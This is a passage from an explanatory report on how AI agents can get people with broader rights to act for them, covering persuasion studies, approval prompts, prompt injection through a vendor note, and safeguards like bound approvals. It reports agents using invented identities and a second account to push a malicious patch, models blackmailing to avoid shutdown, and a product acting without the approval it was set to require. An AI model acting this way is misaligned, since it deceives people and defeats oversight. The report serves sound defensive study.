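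Based on the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anybody, though it says this reading may change. If so, the tip had a different origin from the maintainer case but would have had the same effect on an investigator who believed it. An agent can also mislead an official by being wrong. In a test, Claudius noticed that its business was still paying a $2 fee after it had decided to close. It wrote an email to the FBI's cybercrime division reporting the fee as an automated theft, according to BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI*. The email never reached the FBI, because the team running the test checks what Claudius sends.

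### How well models persuade people

How likely a person is to give in depends partly on how persuasive the agent is. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with people in four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers assigned the partner at random and did not tell participants whether it was a model or a person. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

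The human persuaders had cash incentives, and several groups had time to prepare. The table shows how much more AI shifted agreement than each group did.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's advantage (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | None | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the issues | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
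| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of practice | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | Two more four-hour sessions, using a tool built around the AI | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |

The last row comes from a slightly different calculation, in which the debaters' gap before coaching was 6.0 points. The debaters included four world champions. During coaching, they could see what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Their own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

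Most of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI sent an average of 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with how much participants thought the partner had made things up.

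The fourth experiment measured donations. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could give it any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence. A follow-up about four and a half months later found no remaining effect on a new donation. For policy opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human effect was no longer detectable.

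None of this measures how often people would misuse their position. The participants were giving an opinion or spending their own bonus, and no rule forbade what the persuader wanted. They had no colleague to consult and no job to lose. They also couldn't test a policy proposal the way a maintainer can test code by running it. Someone who is ready to change their mind about a tax may still refuse to pay an invoice that has no order number.

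However, maintainers do much of their work by exchanging text with strangers, which is the setting Hackenburg and colleagues studied. A reviewer who receives 37 claims about a change will struggle to check them all. An agent trying to get one change merged doesn't need to persuade the reviewer for long, so the fading of persuasion over ten months gives little protection.

Researchers could give people a simulated job with written rules and records to consult, have an AI ask for something the rules forbid, and count how many people comply. Smith and colleagues ran a similar test on AI overseers and found that deception raised approvals more than persuasion or threats did, but people might well behave differently.

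### Whether the concept fits people

The argument for extending Hardy's concept to people starts from how permissions are checked. GitHub allows a merge because of who the maintainer is, whatever prompted the decision, and a bank accepts a manager's payment on the same basis. These rights are usually broad. A maintainer can merge any change to the project, much as home files license let the compiler write to any file in its directory, and somebody else often proposes the change. On this view, an organisation that wants to know what an agent can do should look at the rights of the people it can reach as well as the agent's own permissions.

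The opposing view is that the comparison treats a person as a mechanism for passing on a right. The compiler had no way to ask why anyone would want debugging text in a billing file, whereas Demir asked questions, tested the answer and stuck to it. When someone lies to an official, the natural description is fraud, which puts the blame on the liar. Calling the official "confused" may shift some of that blame to the victim. Many people also hold rights so that they can use discretion, and no unforgeable reference can limit that discretion without defeating its purpose.

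The ability to refuse does not by itself rule people out as confused deputies, because language models can refuse too, and security researchers still call agents confused deputies. Refusal makes each attempt less likely to succeed, but as the example of the 100 maintainers illustrates, that may not be enough when the agent can try again with almost no effort.

The problem doesn't require deceit either. Hardy never says whether his user meant any harm, and on Anthropic's reading the Philadelphia tip was not an attempt to deceive. A theory that treated the lie as the whole wrong would not cover a detective who acted on that tip. But whether someone lied matters a great deal in deciding who is responsible for the damage, and Hardy's analysis doesn't help with that decision.

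The objection about discretion is the strongest of the three. Hardy's repair worked because one fact, whether the user could write to the file, settled whether the compiler should write debugging output there. No such fact settles whether a maintainer should accept a stranger's patch. The stranger has no right to a merge, and accepting good work from people without that right is part of the maintainer's job. A reference could identify the patch exactly without showing whether it was any good, just as the grants in *DelegateGuard* could not be used to distinguish a useful review comment from a leaked secret.

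The concept therefore seems useful for working out how far an agent's influence extends, but much less useful for working out what a maintainer should decide. It can still help people design a role so that fewer decisions depend on discretion.

### People who help knowingly

A person who understands a request and grants it is not a confused deputy. One test is whether the person would have gone ahead if she had known who was asking and what the act would do. If the maintainer in July had merged the code, he or she would have been wrong about both. Someone who knows that an agent wrote a patch but misses the malware in it has still been misled about what matters, which is what the patch does. But if a maintainer reads, tests and merges a harmless patch, she has used the right to merge as the project intends, even if the agent's false name fooled her.

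Willingly helping an agent can be a betrayal, as when a maintainer comes to share an agent's aim and merges code that the project forbids, but it can also be defensible. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) includes models that coached whistleblowers among its case studies. An employee who releases her company's records after such coaching deliberately uses access that the agent lacks. Whether she was right depends on what the records reveal and whom she gives them to.

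The same report mentions earlier experiments in which models would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. Coercion is different again, because someone who gives in to blackmail knows whose purpose the act serves. Better information would not help them, but a safe way to report the threat might.

Hackenburg and colleagues' findings could apply to both willing and deceived helpers. A helper is willing if the agent persuaded them with accurate claims, and deceived if it relied on false ones, which participants in the study could rarely identify. The distinction determines what a company should spend money on, because training staff to spot fake identities protects those who would refuse if they knew the truth but does not stop those who agree with the agent.

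### Purchase orders, call-backs and second signatures

Institutions have long dealt with strangers who want staff to use a right the staff hold. Defenders of the comparison can point out that offices already do much of what capabilities do, by limiting a right to specific cases.

A purchase order names a supplier, the goods and a price. If a clerk may pay only invoices that match an order, a stranger can't get paid just by sending a persuasive email, because the clerk has no general right to pay. Like a capability, the order both identifies the payment and authorises it. An order is easier to forge than a capability, so the clerk has to check it against the company's own records. Someone also has to raise the order, and an agent that persuades that person will get a genuine one.

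A call-back protects details that may change, such as a supplier's bank account. Before a company pays into a new account, someone telephones the supplier on a number already on file, because a number taken from the request could lead back to the requester. Meta's recovery system needed the same rule for reset links. The agent in July attempted something close to answering its own call-back when it used its second account to confirm what the first had said. If the project accepted approvals only from its own maintainers, that comment would not have counted as one, though it could still have influenced the person reading it.

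Calling back confirms who is making a request, but some offices have to accept messages from people who won't identify themselves. The Philadelphia tip, for example, came without a phone number. Rejecting every anonymous tip would make the police harder to mislead, but they would also lose witnesses who are afraid to give their names. They can instead require evidence from another source before acting on a tip, which keeps the line open to those witnesses while limiting what a single message can cause.

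A second approval helps most when the two people decide independently. In the example with 100 projects, suppose each project now needs two maintainers to agree, and each maintainer has the same 2% chance of giving in. The chance per project falls to 0.04%, and the chance of at least one harmful merge across all 100 falls from 87% to about 4%. But if the second maintainer approves half of the harmful changes that the first has approved, the chance per project is 1%, and the chance across all 100 is about 63%. Independence is hard to ensure when the same agent can write to both maintainers. In the July case, the agent emailed two maintainers under invented names.

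Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that slowing the exchange could also help. A project could limit how much text a newcomer may post, or have reviewers wait a day before merging. That would reduce the advantage AI gets from volume, though the slowed-down AI in the study was still as persuasive as coached debaters.

All these safeguards work best when an office can say in advance what a proper request looks like, which is possible for most payments but harder for code. A project can insist that the version it merges is exactly the version somebody reviewed. That rule would have mattered in July, because the agent changed its code after Demir's warning. But a maintainer still has to read the code and decide whether to accept it. These safeguards therefore answer the objection about discretion for routine transactions, but for open-ended judgements they can only raise the number of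 people an agent has to fool from one to several.

### Limiting whom an agent can reach

An operator can also restrict what the agent sends to people. If nothing the agent writes can reach a maintainer, the agent can't get the maintainer to use their rights for it.

Since the incident, AISI has said it will grant internet access in an evaluation only when somebody can justify it, and that it is building monitoring to block actions outside an agent's task. Anthropic has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring is reliable. According to Search Engine Journal, that monitoring blocked all the reported cases when Anthropic tested it on them, though this was an easy test because Anthropic already knew what to look for.

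In its report, Anthropic announced no change to web access in its products for customers. Many of those customers use agents to answer email or work on shared code, and both jobs require the agent to write to people who have rights it lacks. Operators can limit such an agent to certain recipients or keep a record of its messages to them. An agent that proposes changes to a project will still have to be allowed to write to the project's maintainers.

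## Whether a person's approval is a check or another confused deputy

Agents also write to their own users, often to ask for permission. Before an agent sends an email or deletes a file, the software around it may show the user a prompt and wait for her to click. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. The agent acts with the user's rights, and she decides whether to let it use them based on what she reads in the prompt. If the agent wrote the prompt, she may check the request no better than Tymshare's compiler did.

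### The case for asking the user

The user is usually the only party who knows what the task is for. If a prompt shows her the client's address before the draft budget goes out, she may recognise it or remember that the client has moved to another firm. She can refuse a payment that every rule allows, or permit an unforeseen step that a fixed list would block.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers can't replace this judgement with testing. Agents choose their own steps, so nobody can list every sequence of actions before release. A reviewer who reads only the finished output will miss some of the errors, so somebody has to judge the actions while the agent is working.

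People also consider things that a list of permissions leaves out. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that they cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A user with time to answer those questions is probably a better judge than any list. But how closely the practitioners watched an agent also depended on how much they trusted it and how busy and tired they were.

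### The four questions at an approval prompt

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a request that a sensible user could easily approve. The user has asked an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent may send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable.

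The vendor's note prompts the agent to request the file's release, which the user has the right to grant. The agent chose the file and may also have written the sentence describing it. The system checks only that somebody clicked "approve" in the user's session. That click releases whatever file the agent names, just as Tymshare's compiler wrote to whatever file its user named. The log records the user's approval, but not that the note misled the agent, which then misled her.

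Unlike the compiler, she can refuse, but that helps only if she knows something missing from the agent's message. As with the maintainer who merges a patch, we can ask whether she would have gone ahead if she had known who was asking and what the action would do. She is a working check if she opens report.csv and finds the raw rows, but the same prompt also lets her approve after reading only the file name, which makes her another confused deputy.

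OWASP, which publishes guidance on software security, lists this problem among the ten main risks of agents as Human-Agent Trust Exploitation. Its announcement (OWASP, 2025) describes "confident, polished explanations" that led human operators to approve harmful actions. Users may be easier to mislead this way than the maintainers and officials whom agents approach as strangers. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are You Sure?* that a person who has delegated a job stops asking whether a message is safe and asks instead whether the job is done.

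### How often users say yes

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

These approval rates don't show how well anyone is reviewing. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 5 of them are harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of the harmful requests lets through 0.5 on average, and a tired one who catches 40% lets through 3. If both approve everything harmless, their average approval rates are 99.55% and 99.8%, a difference that is easy to miss in a monthly report. Yet if each catch is independent, the chance that at least one harmful request gets through is about 41% for the careful reviewer and 99% for the tired one.

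To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. At the overall rate, a reviewer would let through an average of 4.3 of the 5 harmful requests in the example. The 40% catch rate assumed there for a tired reviewer is higher than the measured rate.

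Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its product, in which a model rather than the user now reviews most actions by default. The model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so a developer with a live database might take more care, but the dangerous command was easy to spot. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes themselves, which makes sense only if they read those prompts more carefully than the testers did.

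A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of those who use the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands in advance, and many of these rules cover anything run through Python, which can do almost whatever the user can. Such a rule is like the compiler's home files license. Someone grants it to save trouble with one harmless command, and it applies to every later command of that type.

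*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` sees a routine command but authorises whatever code is in the script.

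### Whether people notice a wrong action

Better approval prompts help, but not enough to make the user's approval a reliable check. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's proposed actions in email, document and purchasing tasks. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces and made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
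|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice case, the last interface shows the instruction to send totals only. Text above the buttons explains that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor. The user decides whether that breaks her instruction. Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the benefit of arranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last interface led to 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful approvals than the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When the harm depended on a chain of several earlier steps,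 volunteers approved 7 of 30 requests with either interface.

Even with the barest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed, but a likely reason for the gap is that half of the volunteers' requests were harmful, while each tester saw one dangerous command among many safe ones. Harmful requests are rare in real work, so the testers' lower rate may be a better estimate of how often people would refuse them there.

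More suspicion also leads users to refuse more harmless requests. If the rates in the table applied to the 1,000 requests, a user shown the best prompt instead of the barest one would refuse about 1.5 more of the 5 harmful requests, but also about 58 more of the 995 harmless ones. Users who rarely saw a harmful request would presumably refuse fewer harmless ones, but they would probably catch fewer harmful ones too.

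Li and colleagues had 303 people use a compromised agent without telling them the study was about security. Each participant did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate with an agent that had read a hidden note in one CV. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual. With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", compared with 20.0% with a constant reminder beside the agent's answers and 25.0% when an alert interrupted the work at a suspicious output. Technical experts did no better than other participants, and seem to have focused on the quality of the agent's work without asking how the agent had produced it.

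These were not approval prompts. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of sizes for the three groups, so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rate. The alert depends on software that can already detect suspicious outputs, and such software could hold the action back instead of relying on the user to read the alert.

More effort does not always help either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw agents whose work contained defects that produced no visible failure. They ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed such a defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, though the number of defects they found varied widely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports that people missed errors when they read lists of an agent's steps, and that a redesigned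 display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. A user who has checked something may therefore be more willing to approve, even if the check could not have revealed the problem.

### How current products ask

Products differ in when they ask for approval, and some do not ask when their settings suggest they will. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 research systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and sorts them by how users state a policy, how the system turns it into internal rules and how it enforces those rules. A user might write a sentence, choose from a list such as "always", "once" and "never", or write program code. A model may then predict or translate the rules, or ordinary software may apply the user's choice exactly. Enforcement may rely on a model's assessment of each action, fixed code or a prompt to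 the user.

Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in the 21 systems: little work for the user, rules with a formal basis, and enforcement that always gives the same result. None fully achieved all three. Michael and Roesner count asking the user as consistent enforcement because the software reliably does what she clicked, but after 50 prompts her click is far from reliable. Only three of the research systems rely on asking her.

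Commercial products ask for approval much more often. Michael and Roesner tried five of them in May and June 2026, and four asked at least some of the time. ChatGPT's ordinary chat asked about every action its permissions covered, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, offered no permissions and opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's Codex asked by default and had a clearly labelled option to let a model review actions instead, but users could only turn that option on or off for all tools at once.

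The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but sometimes went ahead without asking. In one case it created an email draft, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a user who had allowed the agent to read or delete files in a folder could not withdraw that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but it was still there if she reopened the old session.

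Nobody outside the companies can see how these products decide, and the products change quickly. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would soon use automatic review by default. Still, a user who chooses "Needs approval" will reasonably believe that nothing happens without her, so she may watch the agent less closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) offers a related hypothesis for future studies to test, that developers review a coding agent's approval requests less closely if they already watch its output and interrupt when necessary. If that is right, their habit protects them only while they are watching.

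### One approval for one action

Hardy's repair tied the choice of a file to the permission to write to it, and an approval can do much the same for an action. It should name the exact action and its values, appear in software that the agent does not control, and be valid for that action only. For example, if an agent proposes to pay a supplier £400, separate software reads the proposed call, shows the user the amount and account number, and links her approval to both. The payment service then refuses any other amount or account, even if the agent changes the request after she approves it.

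When a user's click isn't tied to a specific operation, it is ambient authority. It shows that the user agreed to something, and the agent fills in the details. Hossain and colleagues note that the action an agent's software carries out can differ from the one the user approved. Zhou and Zhang's scheme, SUDP, prevents this by keeping the user's credentials with a custodian, a program separate from the agent. The user approves a description of the operation in a standard form, and the custodian carries out only the operation that matches it.

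Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, an essay by the product manager Vivek Vuppala, follows one request through such a system. An employee, Emily, asks an agent to request permission to view a customer's dashboard. The agent shows her exactly what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one action she allowed, submitting a single request for viewing access. A different dashboard or a higher level of access needs a new confirmation, and an unused confirmation expires. If the connection fails after the request has gone through, an identical retry returns the original tracking number instead of creating a second request.

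The approval must also come from Emily. If the agent can click the approval button itself, the record doesn't show that she approved the request. For riskier requests, Vuppala would require something the agent cannot produce, such as a fingerprint or a tap on a passkey, a login credential stored on her device. This proves that she was present, but not that she read the prompt.

Expiry matters because circumstances change between the click and the action. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a message still waiting to be sent when its recipient's contact details change or the user withdraws her approval. Software should therefore check the approval again when it acts.

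People naturally treat an approval as covering more than was agreed to, and models do too. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user tells an agent to "cancel my job", and it picks the job with the most similar name, which may belong to somebody else. The model that reviews Claude Code's actions let through 17% of 52 real actions that exceeded what the user had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. For instance, a user had asked the agent to clean up some code but had not mentioned overwriting its history. If each approval were tied to one action, the reviewing model would not have to infer what the user had agreed to.

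The agent's account of an action is also poor evidence. Anthropic removes the agent's messages before its reviewing model sees a session, so that the agent cannot persuade the reviewer, and found that performance fell when the reviewer saw both those messages and the results of tool calls. A person may need the agent's explanation to see why a step is necessary, and the approval prompt can include it as long as it is separate from the facts that other software has recorded.

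Exact wording isn't enough, though. The request to send report.csv to the auditor and the command `python3 setup.py` were both exact. In Hossain and colleagues' study, people who saw the exact values still approved 43.3% of the harmful requests. The prompt has to show what the action will do, which for a file includes its contents and where they came from. When software can't work that out, the prompt should make that clear.

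In Hardy's repair, the user chose the file and handed over the reference, whereas an approving user usually accepts a choice the agent has made. When there are few options, she can choose for herself. In Vuppala's example, if two dashboards match Emily's request, the agent asks her which one she means. Picking from a list supplied by trusted software works like the file chooser, because the user approves an item by selecting it. It also requires her to think about the target, which an "approve" button does not.

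### Fewer and larger approvals

Applying the rule to every step would exhaust the people it is meant to protect. At the median time per request for Hossain and colleagues' best interface, 1,000 requests would take more than nine hours. One participant in *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) said of having to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Most developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* found supervision demanding, even when their overall workload had fallen.

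One remedy is to ask the user only about actions that would be hard to undo. Suppose rules automatically allow the 950 of the 1,000 requests where a mistake would be easy to undo, and all 5 harmful requests are among the other 50. The user could review those 50 in under half an hour. If she catches 90% of the harmful ones, an average of 0.5 get through. Even if the rules wrongly allow one harmful request, the expected total is 1.4, less than half of what the tired reviewer lets through when she reviews all 1,000.

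Tony Garcia, chief information and security officer at the financial technology company Infineo, also says in TechTarget's *The human in the loop is falling asleep* that people should decide on whatever cannot be undone. He considers overwhelmed reviewers a bigger threat to ordinary companies than manipulative agents. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists payments, deletions, permission changes, password handling and messages to outsiders as actions that each need an explicit policy, though not all the same one. Messages are easy to overlook because sending one takes only a moment, but it cannot be taken back once the recipient has read it.

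For long tasks, the timing of checks matters too. Zhou and colleagues built a model that weighs the time a user spends on checks against the time lost when an early mistake spoils later steps. In a simplified example, a task has 30 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of an error, and the user always notices an error when she checks. If she checks only at the end, there is a 45% chance that the agent must repeat all 30 steps, which averages about 14 repeated steps per task, counting only the first repeat. If she checks after every ten steps, the average falls to between five and six. Checking after every step reduces it to less than one, but requires 30 checks.

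In Zhou and colleagues' test with 48 participants, 81% preferred checks at intervals to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time with the interval checks. In their model, the agent can redo a step it got wrong, so the model doesn't justify waiting until the next checkpoint to ask about a payment.

A single approval can also cover a whole plan. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual prompts. Some of those rejections must reflect taste rather than danger, but they suggest that people read the plans. Experienced developers already work this way to some extent. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 of them for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they set limits beforehand, worked out plans with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results.

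Whether a larger approval is safe depends on whether its contents are fixed. A user can approve 12 invoices at once if she sees each account and amount and the approval covers only those payments. "Allow the agent to pay invoices" also takes one click, but it lets the agent choose the payees later, perhaps from an email that has not yet arrived. A plan to "pay the supplier named in the message" has the same weakness, so the agent should ask again once it has read the message and knows the account.

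A bad item can go unnoticed in a long list, just as it can in a long series of prompts. Few people will compare every account number in a batch of 200 payments with the supplier's records. Ordinary software can make that comparison and put any accounts the company has never paid before at the top. If there are three, the user can focus on those payments and telephone the suppliers before she approves the batch.
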